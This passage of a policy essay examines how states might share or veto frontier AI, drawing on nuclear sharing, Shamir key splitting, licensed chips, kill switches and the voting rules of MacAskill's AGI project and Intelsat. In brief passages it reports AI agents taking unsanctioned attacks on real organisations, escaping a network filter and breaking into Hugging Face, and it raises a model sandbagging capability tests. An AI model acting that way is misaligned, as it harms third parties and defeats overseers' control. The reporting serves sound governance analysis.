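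Britain could fire its Polaris missiles on its own, but it had only a veto over the 60 Thor missiles. The United States had thousands of other nuclear weapons that it could fire without British consent. Similarly, a lagging state with a veto over one AI model could not stop the leader from deploying any others it had.

None of this permanently settled allied doubts. Thor helped repair relations between London and Washington after the Suez crisis of 1956, but the missiles stood above ground and took about 15 minutes to prepare for launch, which made them a tempting target for a first strike. Skybolt's cancellation showed the risk of closing a national programme and relying on a promised delivery. Britain recovered because it was a close ally with its own warheads, advantages that a rival state without an AI programme wouldn't have. Charles de Gaulle rejected a similar offer of Polaris and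 kept building a French force.

West Germany is the hardest case for judging whether sharing nuclear weapons prevents proliferation. It explored joint nuclear work with France and Italy in 1957 and 1958, hosted American nuclear weapons, and never built its own. Sharing may have helped, but the political scientist Gene Gerzhoy, in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015), attributes much of this restraint to American threats to withdraw protection. Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser's *Signaling Alliance Commitments* (2014) found that formal alliances with nuclear powers seemed to deter attacks, but that stationing nuclear weapons on the ally's soil didn't add to the effect. The study didn't measure how safe allied governments felt, so the weapons may have reassured West Germany more than they deterred the Soviet Union.

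The historian Marc Trachtenberg traces the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1962 largely to Moscow's fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany. The end of the Multilateral Force, a proposed NATO nuclear fleet, made it easier for Washington and Moscow to agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The allies instead got a consultative body, the Nuclear Planning Group.

### What AI changes

The second key on a Thor missile worked because the warhead was a physical object that an American officer could guard. A recipient that holds a model's weights can copy them, so a second key would have to control every machine that could run a copy.

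Shared AI also becomes outdated much faster than shared missiles. Polaris served in British submarines from 1968 to 1996. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing about sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since exceeded that trend. A year-old model would still find flaws in old software, but its owner might face an attacker with a far better model.

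The advantage over everyone else may also be short. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the Chinese model finished the simulated attack, called The Last Ones, in 1 of 10 attempts when British and American testers examined it in July, about three months after Mythos Preview first did so. Moonshot later released the weights. The gap was wider on a harder measure. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* says leading American models achieved full exploits in 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none.

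A missile launch is hard to hide, but an intruder can stay in a computer network for months without being noticed. Russian intelligence spent much of 2020 inside US government networks, which it had entered through tampered updates from the software company SolarWinds, and the victims learned of it only in December. An ally could veto an offensive cyber operation only if it knew the operation was being planned, and such operations usually depend on secrecy.

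Nuclear arrangements also assumed that a person would decide to attack. AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents in its own cyber testing had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It later examined why Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned attack through a software supply chain. Requiring two keys stops either government from acting alone, but it helps much less if both approve a defensive task and the model attacks someone else.

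### Two guarantees in place of sharing

A leader could instead keep its capability and accept limits on it. Aarne and Petrie describe two kinds of guarantee it might offer. A balance-of-power guarantee would keep AI from putting any major state far ahead of the others. A sovereignty guarantee would let the leader pull ahead but bar it from threatening other states' independence, in particular by undermining their nuclear deterrents.

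States could keep the balance of power roughly even by capping the size of models, the computation used to train them, or the total capacity of data centres. But researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation, and a state with more chips could use more AI systems to find them. A cap on measured ability would address this directly, but it would need tests that no state could game. The leading state could also share its best models, give rivals a veto over deployment, or join them in a single project. States could also freeze the size of their armed forces, for example by agreeing not to build huge fleets of drones. That assumes AI needs new hardware to matter in war, and Aarne and Petrie warn that better strategy, cyberattacks or persuasion might not need any.

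A sovereignty guarantee could name particular technologies that the leader won't build, such as highly advanced missile defence. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar promise in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The United States gave the required six months' notice and withdrew in 2002 to build missile defences. A broader guarantee would rule out powerful non-nuclear offensive weapons, which would also protect states that have no nuclear deterrent. Chips might one day verify that the AI in a drone will refuse offensive missions, though Aarne and Petrie rank this among their most speculative ideas.

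They expect leading states to strongly prefer the sovereignty guarantee, because it would remove a rival's reason to attack first and still leave the leader most of the gains from its AI. Keeping the balance level would mean giving up a large advantage or sharing it. Lagging states may prefer a level balance because of technologies that nobody has thought of yet. Suppose a lagging state accepts a list of banned weapons and lets the leader pull ahead, and ten years later the leader's scientists find a way to locate submarines that isn't on the list. The lagging state can ask for a new clause, but by then it is far behind in technology and wealth and has little to bargain with. It does better to demand a level balance now, while it still has enough economic and military power to bargain.

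A small calculation shows how sensitive the bargain is to this. In the earlier worked example, acting now was worth 0.3 to the lagging state. Say that a sovereignty guarantee is worth 0.35 if it holds, and nothing if an unlisted technology gets round it, which happens with probability u. The state accepts only if

0.35(1 − u) ≥ 0.3

so u can't be more than about 14%. Over decades of research by machines, a cautious government could easily put it higher. The threshold depends on the invented values, and a guarantee worth 0.6 would survive a u of 50%.

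The leader could make a broader promise to renounce anything that would undermine a nuclear deterrent, including technology that hasn't been invented yet. Aarne and Petrie think that verifying this promise would, in the long run, require monitoring the leader's entire research system. Such monitoring might become possible if most of that research eventually runs on chips that can report their own use, but it would be very intrusive.

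A balance-of-power guarantee is easier to check, at least where it caps chips or computation, but harder to negotiate. The parties have to agree on which balance to preserve, and a state that expects to catch up by itself won't want to freeze its present position. The guarantee also offers less to countries outside the group of major powers it keeps in balance. Estonia, for instance, could face several equally strong powers, and might be better off with the broader promise against offensive weapons if anyone could verify it.

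## Vetoes built into keys and chips

A veto that exists only in a treaty works as long as the leading state honours it. The second key on a Thor missile was a stronger veto, because nobody could arm the warhead without it. Engineers could put a similar lock on an AI model's weights, so that nobody can read the file until several governments agree, or on the chips, so that they cannot do some or all work without those governments' consent. The technology for locking files is old and well tested, but chip locks that would hold against the state that owns the chips are still mostly at the design stage.

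### Splitting a key

A threshold scheme splits a key among n parties so that any k of them can use it and fewer can't. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. Its simplest form works because two points determine a line and one point doesn't.

Suppose three governments want to lock up the number 5 so that any two of them can recover it. A computer picks a random slope, here 3, and draws the line

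y = 5 + 3x (modulo 17)

"Modulo 17" means that numbers start again from 0 after 16, much as the hours on a clock start again after 12. The computer gives the first government the line's height at x = 1, which is 8, the second its height at x = 2, which is 11, and the third its height at x = 3, which is 14. If the first and third governments compare shares, they can tell that the line rises by 6 over two steps, so its slope is 3. Subtracting 3 from 8 gives the height at x = 0, which is the secret, 5. The other two pairs get the same answer.

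A government with only one share learns nothing about the secret. The first government knows that the line passes through 8 at x = 1, but every possible secret has exactly one slope that fits. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 8, and if it were 9, the slope would be 16. Because the computer chose the slope at random, all 17 secrets remain equally likely, so a faster computer wouldn't help the government find the right one.

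A threshold of six needs a curve that takes six points to determine. Real keys are numbers about 77 digits long. Governments can encrypt the enormous file of weights with an ordinary key and split only the key.

ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's naming system, already protects its most important signing key in a similar way. At least three of seven trusted people from different countries have to attend before anyone can use it. Both vaults that hold the equipment are in the United States.

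### Nine founders, six shares

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note by the philosopher William MacAskill, applies the idea to a project run by several governments. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, he means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Each would hold part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model. MacAskill wants to stop the United States from taking the model for itself once the project has succeeded. He suggests using Shamir's method or something like it, "if technically feasible".

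Any six of the nine founders, or two-thirds, can decrypt the weights, and any four can block decryption by withholding their shares. The weights would stay encrypted if five shares were stolen, and the founders could still decrypt them if three were lost.

This scheme gives the United States no special position. Of the 84 possible groups of six founders, 28 exclude the United States, so six allies could unlock the model against its wishes. The United States would need three partners to stop them, even though the same proposal's voting rules would let it block a major decision alone. Cryptographers could close this gap by making the American share necessary. In the small example, they could write 5 as 12 + 10, which is 22, or 5 modulo 17. The United States would hold the 12, and the eight allies would hold shares of the 10, any five of which would recover it. Unlocking would then require the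 United States and five allies, so the United States could block it alone, as could any four allies together. The United States would probably insist on something like this.

Splitting the weights also limits how far the technology spreads. *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* discusses the satellite consortium that inspired MacAskill's plan, and a reply in its comments suggests giving members encrypted chunks of the weights instead of full copies. Each member would then have some control over the model but couldn't run it alone.

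But encrypting the file protects the model only in storage. A chip needs the actual weights to answer a question, so they must ordinarily be readable somewhere. If six founders unlock the model in a Virginia data centre, whoever controls the building might keep a readable copy, and the founders couldn't then withdraw their consent. The problem starts during training, which creates the weights on somebody's chips before anyone can encrypt the finished file. In MacAskill's plan, half of the computing would be in the United States, so the other founders would have to trust American hardware as well as the cryptography.

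### Keeping a running model locked

Confidential computing is the commercial technology for this. The processor encrypts data that leaves a protected area and decrypts it only inside, where the machine's operator isn't supposed to be able to read it. The processor also has a signing key from the factory. It uses this key to sign an attestation, a statement of which chip it is and what software it is running.

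The founders could combine attestation with a split key. Each founder's server would check the chip's statement and send its share of the key only if the chip was running the agreed software. The chip would assemble the key inside the protected area, decrypt the weights there, and lose the key when it restarted. The founders would then have to send their shares again, so they would have a veto at every restart, and they could require regular restarts to make that decision more frequent.

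The technology has improved quickly. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* reported in April 2025 that the available versions didn't yet support work spread across several graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing), as frontier models require. In January 2026 Nvidia announced that its Vera Rubin system would extend the protection across a rack of 72 GPUs. The protection appears to slow models only modestly. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* (Zhu et al., 2024) measured a slowdown of less than 7% on typical language-model queries, and almost none for larger models.

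Physical security is a bigger problem than speed. In October 2025 academic researchers reported that, with physical access to Intel and AMD server processors, they had extracted secret keys from the chips' protected areas. Both manufacturers consider such attacks outside what these products are designed to resist. A bank renting cloud servers can accept this risk, since the cloud company has little reason to attack its own machines. The risk is greater for a founder that fears the host government, because the host can enter the building. The other founders would also have to trust the manufacturer to say which chips are genuine, and Nvidia, Intel and AMD are all American.

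Computing on encrypted data would remove the need to trust the host with readable weights. In homomorphic encryption, a machine calculates with encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted answer. In secure multi-party computation, several parties hold shares of the numbers and calculate together without assembling them. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* that several parties could use multi-party computation to govern one model, for instance when they have pooled their data or computing power to build it, or when they disagree about its use.

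Suppose the three governments from the earlier example also hold shares of a second secret, 2, on the line y = 2 + 6x. Those shares are 8, 14 and 3. Each government adds its own two shares. The totals are 16, 8 and 0, and any two of them recover 7, the sum of the secrets. The governments reveal neither secret and exchange no messages until they combine their totals. Multiplying two secrets does require messages, and a large model performs billions of multiplications for each token.

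This makes the method slow. Bluemke and colleagues explain that homomorphic encryption needs heavy computation even for fairly simple tasks, while multi-party computation needs less computation but far more network traffic. Dong, Lu and colleagues' *PUMA* (2023) took about five minutes to produce one token from a model with seven billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model has. An ordinary server produces many tokens a second from a model of that size.

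Specialised hardware may eventually make this kind of computing faster. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (October 2026) describes one such accelerator and reports tests with an emulated module on a real Nvidia A100 GPU, a reduced-scale prototype and a simulation. Its headline figures come from the simulation, because nobody can add the module to a commercial A100. If this kind of computing became fast enough, the founders would have a continuous veto, since the model would stop answering as soon as too many of them disconnected. For now, they would have to rely on secure chips to run a frontier model at a useful speed.

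### Chips that need several signatures

The most detailed plan for a veto built into chips uses the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, the same sealed security processor that would make controlled deployment possible. Aarne and Petrie propose that the factory load each processor with the public keys of a set of approvers, probably major states or blocs. An approver signs a change to the chip's rules with a private key that it keeps secret, and the chip checks the signature with the matching public key. The chip accepts the change only if every approver has signed it, so a single refusal keeps the old rules in place.

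This is a veto over changes to the rules, not over training. If the current rules allow any training run, the leader can keep training even if a lagging state refuses to sign any change. To stop a run, the lagging state needs rules that already forbid large runs without its consent. Negotiators would therefore have to settle the most important question, whether large runs need consent, before the first chip left the factory. Aarne and Petrie describe a strict starting point in which the chips refuse all large computations and the approvers add exceptions over time. They think a major incident might persuade governments to accept it.

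Each set of rules would also expire, perhaps after three months, according to a clock on the chip. The owner would have to install the next version or the chip would lock. This would force owners to adopt security fixes and stricter rules. The first versions might last only a month, in case engineers found bugs, and later ones could last longer. If the approvers couldn't agree on new rules, a majority of them could extend the old ones.

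Expiry also makes a remote off-switch possible. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* points out that a chip's owner controls what information reaches it and could block a command to stop. But the owner can't forge a signed command to continue, so the reliable way to switch off a distant chip is to give it an operating licence that expires and then decline to renew it.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) divides such a system into a licence, a meter and a way of slowing the chip. The licence states how much work the chip may do and can name the particular device. The meter counts the work, for instance in clock cycles or units of energy, and the chip slows or stops when it has used up its allowance. Governments could require a licence for all use or only for large training runs. They could also decide whether one government's signature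 is enough or all must sign.

A chip whose rules have expired could fall back on a permanent set of permitted computations instead of locking completely. Aarne and Petrie compare this set to a bill of rights. Small clusters of chips with little bandwidth to the outside world could run anything, and larger ones could run models the approvers had certified as safe. If the approvers certified most popular models, most of the chips that serve customers could run without a licence, and a veto would mainly affect people developing new models.

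The fallback's permanence is also its main weakness. Nobody could force owners to update it, so an error in the permitted list would remain, as would a model that turned out to be more dangerous than its certifiers thought. Aarne and Petrie expect the fallback to be too difficult for early versions of the chips.

### When approvers abuse the rules

Suppose the three approvers are the United States, China and the EU, and all three must sign to extend the rules. As the expiry date approaches, any one of them can threaten to let everyone's chips lock unless it gets money, technology or an unrelated concession. Requiring fewer signatures for an extension removes that threat but creates others.

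| Signatures needed to extend the old rules | Refusals needed to block an extension | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Three | One | Any approver can hold the others hostage |
| Two | Two | Two approvers can combine against the third |
| One | Three | One approver can quietly keep the old rules for itself |

In the last row, all three sign stricter rules, but one also extends the old rules for some of its own data centres. Chips could attest to which rules they are running, although a government could claim to have lost the chips that failed to report. Aarne and Petrie also consider keeping each approver's signing key in a protected processor that can't approve two conflicting versions, but leave the details to further research.

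The power to hold everyone's chips hostage by letting them lock would give the lagging state what it needed in the worked bargain, a control right that would preserve its bargaining strength after the leader's breakthrough. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that some people would welcome this power as a way to demand a fairer distribution of benefits or more safety. The leader would have to decide whether to expose its whole AI industry to such demands in exchange for the lagging state's restraint.

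Replacing unanimity with a vote encourages collusion. If a change needs k of n votes, a state must hold more than n − k votes to block it alone. With seven votes and a threshold of five, a state with two votes can be outvoted by the states holding the other five. Those states might slow down a type of chip that it uses more than anyone else, or pressure it to share its technology. Major states would therefore probably insist on being approvers with a veto. Smaller states could share one approver's position as a bloc.

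One drawback of requiring unanimity is that the approver most willing to accept risk decides when the rules get stricter. Suppose each approver independently has an 80% chance of supporting a proposed restriction. The restriction would pass about 51% of the time with three approvers, 33% with five and 13% with nine. Real governments influence one another, so the odds might be better, but adding approvers still makes agreement slower and no more likely.

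The most serious failure is one state escaping the limits while the others remain bound by them. If it found a flaw that freed its own chips, it could refuse to sign the update that would free everyone else's. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a feasibility survey of such designs, adds that putting all enforcement in one guarantee processor makes enforcement easier to protect but creates a single point of failure.

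Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask when a state would break an agreement. Keeping the agreement is worth 1. Winning a race is worth U, and losing one is worth nothing. If an unrestrained race has a chance d of ending in catastrophe, and the state that breaks out first has a chance w of winning, the agreement holds as long as

U(1 − d)w < 1

With U = 1.5 and d = 0.1, the agreement holds if w is below 0.74. Say that chips only report what they are doing, with no built-in restrictions. The other side can respond as soon as it detects a violation, and w might be 0.6, which is low enough. If the chips enforce the rules and one side has escaped them, the other side is stuck for a while and w might be 0.9. The agreement would then hold only if the chance of catastrophe in a race were at least 26%. (The 0.6 and 0.9 are illustrative.)

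Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than one based on enforced rules. This counts against building a veto into the hardware, but their argument depends on the other side being able to race once it detects a violation. A state that has closed its AI programme can't race, so it would gain much less from a prompt warning than from a hardware restriction that worked. Verification also leaves large numbers of unrestricted chips ready for use, so if the agreement collapsed, a very fast race could follow.

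*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a middle option in which each state commits its own chips to a set of rules that it can't revoke for a fixed period. The states could take turns locking part of their stock, so that none had to commit all its chips before the others did. If they promised to renew well before the period ended, a missed renewal would give the other states some warning before the commitment expired.

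### What the veto should cover

A veto could apply to all computing, to new training runs or to new deployments. Aarne and Petrie think a veto over all computing would be the simplest, because each bloc could disable much of the others' AI capacity by declining to renew licences. They don't expect states to use it often. It would be valuable because it would make whoever leads in AI negotiate, much as the threat of sabotage would, but without anyone attacking a data centre.

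The drawback of this simplicity is that refusing a licence would switch off models used by hospitals and banks along with the suspicious training run, and other states might refuse licences in return. A government would hesitate to do this over a minor violation, and the leader would know it. The chips' fallback rules would make the veto easier to use by keeping ordinary services running.

A veto over training runs would prevent a dangerous model from being built. To enforce it, the chips would have to recognise training and add up the calculations across thousands of devices. They would also need a definition of which runs advance the frontier, and the approvers would have to keep revising it as methods improved. The chips could pause training for automated tests of the model's abilities, but a developer might train its model to underperform on them. Even a perfect training veto wouldn't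 stop the leader from running many more copies of the models it already had.

A veto over deployments would deal with those extra copies, and the veto holder could examine a finished model before deciding. But by then the leader would have the model and a strong reason to ignore the objection. The veto would have to cover internal deployment as well as public release, and the weights would have to be unreadable outside the protected chips. The chip also can't detect the purpose of most requests, such as whether someone looking for software flaws intends to fix them.

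| Veto over | What the chip must check | When the veto acts | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computing | A valid licence | Whenever a licence expires | Shuts down harmless uses too |
| New training runs | The size and type of the run | Before the model exists | Leaves existing models free to spread |
| New deployments | Which model is running, and at what scale | After training | The leader already has the model |

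A training veto with generous fallback rules is probably the best of these for a state that mainly fears the leader's next model, as long as it covers nearly all of the leader's chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that older chips would keep running for years with few or no guarantees. Suppose the leader's computing capacity doubles every year and every new chip has the lock. After two years, three-quarters of its capacity is locked, but the unlocked quarter equals its entire original capacity. The leader could still train anything it could have trained at the start, and probably something better, because methods improve.

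Aarne and Petrie propose a census of existing chips to reduce this problem, and they hope owners would return some for conversion. A state that can manufacture chips could also leave the agreement gradually by making new ones without the lock. The other states would have time to react, and Aarne and Petrie point out that no single state has a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips.

### Shut-off switches at data centres

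MacAskill's proposal adds a cruder protection to the split weights. The project's data centres would have kill switches that the leaders of all nine founding states could use. Both protections are there in case the United States seizes the data centres after the project has built AGI. The draft treaty attached to the Forethought note mentions neither, though it places half of the computing on American territory.

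A switch that sends a stop signal to Virginia would be weakest if a government seized the data centre there, because that government could cut the connection. An expiring licence would be more reliable, but with three-month licences, a government that seized the data centre just after a renewal could still use it for nearly three months. One-day licences would limit that use to a day but make the project depend on nine governments renewing on time.

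The number of governments needed for a renewal matters just as much. Suppose each founder independently has a 1% chance of missing each renewal through a technical fault. If all nine must renew four times a year, the chance of at least one accidental shutdown in a year is about 30%. If any six are enough, a shutdown requires at least four to miss the same renewal, and the chance falls to roughly one in 200,000. But a founder that objects would then need three others to withhold renewal too.

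If each of the nine leaders had a switch that could shut down the whole project, any of them could misuse it. A government in a trade dispute could threaten to use its switch. A new leader might oppose the project altogether, and a hostile intelligence service would need to compromise only one leader. Requiring several leaders to act together would make a shutdown harder to abuse but slower in an emergency.

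MacAskill doubts that Washington would accept the switches. He passes on a suggestion from the researcher Lukas Finnveden that each founder should own a fixed fraction of the GPUs and be able to destroy only its own. A leader who misused that power would mostly hurt his own country. But this limit also weakens the protection, because the United States would still have its own GPUs after the other founders had destroyed theirs.

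Destroying chips remotely would also go against the design proposed in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. That design separates the mechanism that disables a chip after tampering from the processor that receives outside messages, so that nobody can trigger the mechanism remotely. An expired licence does less damage, because the approvers can renew it once they settle their dispute.

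Anyone who holds a switch also needs to know when to use it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that both technical staff and leaders should be able to start an emergency pause in a project run by the US government. Staff who work with the model are likely to notice a problem first. A prime minister in another country might learn of it from the project's leaders, the people he was supposed to restrain.

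Licences could also give a government more power over its own citizens. If each chip needed a licence from the country where it operated, officials could shut down a newspaper's or a political opponent's computers while leaving others alone. Aarne and Petrie suggest accepting a licence from any one of several major states, so that a user's chips would stop working only if all of those states refused. That would protect individual users, but it wouldn't help a lagging state stop the leader, because the leader could license its own chips.

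### What exists in 2026

Threshold schemes are in routine use. Confidential computing is on sale, but a state should not trust the protection it currently offers against a hostile host. Licensed chips exist in a limited commercial form. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* gives the example of Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy a licence to unlock certain processor functions. It describes research on licensing for AI as being at an early stage.

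No state has a working veto over another state's AI through keys or chips. The multi-government chip remains a proposal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April 2026, cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the technology and another four years to deploy it widely. If the firms began in January 2027, they would reach wide deployment between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

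A rougher version, described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, could come sooner. It would combine existing confidential computing with custom network cards, locks, tamper-evident seals and cameras. The paper predicted that demand for better model security would encourage this work, as would American export rules, particularly a January 2025 framework that would have required strict security at some foreign data centres. The Commerce Department dropped that framework in May 2025.

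Chip makers and foreign buyers may also resist. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors or kill switches and argued that they never should. An open design with several approvers would be different from a secret switch controlled by the US government, but its supporters would have to convince the Chinese government of that.

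Another approach doesn't require a processor that both sides trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording digital fingerprints of all the data entering and leaving a cluster, using optical splitters and reconfigurable chips already on the market. It estimates that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs producing 200 million tokens a second would send out about 40 gigabytes a second for the equipment to process. The complete system is still conceptual. It could help a lagging state check what the leader's computers had done, but the state would need another way to stop them.

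## Votes and board seats over development decisions

Chips that could enforce a veto are still years away. For now, a state that wants a say in another country's AI projects has to rely on people to honour a vote in an international body, a seat on a company's board or a right to refuse consent. Lawyers can create such rights in weeks, and several AI companies already have some version of them. But these rights are easy to get round, and a state could hold one for years before finding out that it doesn't work.

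### What a veto holder needs

The right has to begin with a list of decisions that need consent. For frontier AI, these would be starting a large training run, using a model inside the organisation that built it, releasing it, transferring its weights and giving it to armed forces. Each needs a definition precise enough to settle disputes. For instance, Forethought's draft treaty for MacAskill's nine-founder project would make members ask permission before training any model of their own with more than 10²⁷ calculations. A developer could stay below that limit by splitting one run into two, or by improving an old model instead of training a new one, so the rule would also have to apply the limit to the combined calculations of related runs.

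A veto holder must hear about a decision before it happens, preferably not only from people who want it approved. The satellite consortium Intelsat wrote this into its founding documents, published in the UK Treaty Series as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). They required COMSAT, the American company that managed the satellites, to give any member's representative the information he needed to do his job. Members could also nominate technicians to help assess designs, but COMSAT had to approve the choice. For AI, the equivalent would be test results, logs and access to the model, along with enough time and experts to make sense of them, though few governments have such experts.

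The rules also need to set a default in advance for when the parties can't agree. If the default is to go ahead, a veto only delays the project, but if the default is to stop, a government can halt the project by not responding. The default should probably depend on the decision, with new training runs waiting for consent and urgent security fixes going ahead while the parties argue.

People who hold a veto need protection from being dismissed for using it. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes vetoes over the military use of AI research, with triggers agreed beforehand, collective decisions, appeals and protection from retaliation. These precautions are sensible, since a company or minister can dismiss one official more easily than a whole committee. The paper's case that vetoes outperform ethics reviews is weaker, because it uses a toy model in which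 responsibility fades as it passes along a chain of people. With six people and the default settings, only about 13% of it remains enforceable. But the model assumes that this rises to 100% as soon as anyone has a binding veto, which is what a sceptic would doubt.

Finally, a veto needs a means of enforcement in case the leader ignores it. Split weights or chip rules could physically stop the model. Without them, the veto holder has to rely on courts or on withholding money or supplies that the leader needs, such as Dutch chip-making machines.

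### Why release is too late

A veto on release alone would still let the leader use the model. Suppose a new model lets a company's researchers do three months' work in two. If a foreign government blocks the release for six months, the company loses six months of sales but does nine months' worth of research, much of which may go into the next model. The objecting government also goes without the model, so it ends up further behind than if it had allowed the release. The leader's armed forces could also use the model during those six months, because giving it to a defence ministry isn't a public release.

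Accidents can happen before release too. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were in a test environment. Press Trust of India reported that in September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and asked an outside chatbot questions. A veto over public release wouldn't have applied to either model at the time.

Extending the veto to internal use is difficult because nobody can find out whether a model is safe without running it. The agreement would need to distinguish testing a model from putting it to work. It might allow a limited number of copies to run without internet access, and require consent before the model writes code for its successor. The company would know whether it was complying, but an outsider would need records from the company's computers to check.

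### Counting votes in MacAskill's project

MacAskill's project would allocate votes by equity. The United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that had agreed to stop training frontier models. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries and to companies. Companies would get a share of the profits but no votes.

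Most questions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. These seem to include when the project starts its own training runs and whether armed forces may use its models, since neither is on the draft treaty's list of major decisions. Members would have to agree on a scaling policy by a two-thirds vote, and that policy might limit training indirectly. The list of major decisions does include the choice of AI company, limits on the values the model is trained to follow, deployment, release of the weights, enforcement, and amendments to the treaty. The list's phrase "when to deploy a model" could cover internal use, but the draft doesn't define it.

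Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. Everyone except the United States together holds at most 48%, so no major decision can pass without the United States. Whether the United States needs anyone else's votes depends on which equity counts towards the total.

| Equity in the total | Points | US share | Two-thirds without help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equity | 100 | 52% | No |
| State-held equity, if companies buy the whole 23% | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
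| Members' equity only, if states buy the whole 23% | 90 | 57.8% | No |
| Members' equity only, if companies buy the whole 23% | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |

If company shares count toward the voting total, they have the same effect as permanent votes against every proposal, and the United States needs nearly 15 more percentage points from other states. If they are excluded, each share sold to a company raises the American percentage of the vote.

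The draft treaty doesn't specify whether non-voting equity counts toward vote share. It makes vote share proportional to equity, requires two-thirds of vote share for a major decision, and gives companies no voting rights. The natural reading is that non-voting equity doesn't count, which would give the United States 67.5%. But the summary of the proposal gives the United States 52% of the votes, which is right only if all the equity counts or states buy everything on sale. The last two rows of the table reflect a second uncertainty, which is whether non-members in good standing can vote with their 10%. The draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members, so non-members might not have a vote. If so, the United States would reach two-thirds once companies had bought 12 of the 23 points.

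The equity would be sold in stages. If unsold equity doesn't count, the United States would have 67.5% of the votes from the first day, when members would be choosing the AI company and the model's basic values.

MacAskill's proposal also requires two-thirds of the founders to consent to major decisions, so any four founders could block one, as with the split weights. This would be the only check on the United States if it had 67.5% of the votes. However, the requirement is in the proposal's summary and main table but not in the draft treaty, which would let a United States with 67.5% amend the treaty by itself.

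The allies would need the founders' test to block a major decision even under the count that looks best for them. If states bought the whole 23%, blocking a decision by equity would take more than a third of all votes. The eight allied founders would have 15% and would need over 18 percentage points more from countries outside the founding group.

A careful drafter could fix these problems by defining the total, adding the founders' test and applying that test to amendments. Getting the United States to agree would be harder. In the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill defends the American majority as possibly the best feasible option, assuming the United States wouldn't accept less. He has also become more hesitant about whether such a project is desirable, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to make AI systems safe.

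### How Intelsat shared its votes

Intelsat's founders tied the voting threshold to the largest member's votes rather than to the total. In the 1964 agreement, the United States had 61 votes out of 100. Fourteen kinds of decision, including the choice of satellite, budgets, contracts and launches, needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member held. The United States could therefore block any of these decisions but couldn't pass one alone, even if members' shares changed. New members together could hold no more than 17% of the votes, which kept the American share above half.

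The vote thresholds reflect careful bargaining. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 votes between them, so the United States also needed European support to reach 12.5. But if the committee failed to decide within 60 days on certain matters, such as a contract or a launch for the first global system, the requirement fell to 8.5, and the United States could go ahead with just those three partners. Britain's 8.4 votes fell just short of meeting the lower requirement alone. The Europeans could therefore delay these decisions by two months, but they could veto only the other matters on the list.

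*Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* reports that members made most decisions unanimously. That could mean that the voting rules hardly mattered, or that they strongly influenced what members proposed and accepted before a vote. For example, the United States may have dropped proposals that it couldn't get 12.5 votes for, and the Europeans may have given way on contracts that they knew they would lose on the sixty-first day.

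The United States later gave up its sole veto. Under the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), which took effect in 1973, no member could cast more than 40% of the votes on the board of governors. A substantive decision needed the support of either four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, whatever their votes. The United States could block the first route alone if it held the full 40%. To block the second, it needed at least three others on the board of about 20 to side with it.

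This precedent is encouraging for a lagging state because the leader peacefully shared more power over time. But everyone had expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, and the 1964 agreement had already committed the members to negotiate permanent terms. MacAskill's draft contains a similar commitment, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. If AGI widens the American lead, those talks would take place when the United States least needed partners. *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* acknowledges that the United States may then be less willing to trade away later influence. An early lead in AI might also give a state the means to ignore the agreement, which an early lead in satellites did not.

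### The Baruch Plan and the veto over punishment

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous atomic work. States that broke the rules would face punishment, with "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". Each permanent member of the Security Council would have had to give up its power to block enforcement action in atomic matters.

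The Soviet Union rejected the American plan, which let the United States keep its atomic bombs until the controls were working. The Soviets wanted states to ban and destroy the bombs first. The commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it. The veto was probably not the only obstacle, since Soviet scientists were already working on a bomb.

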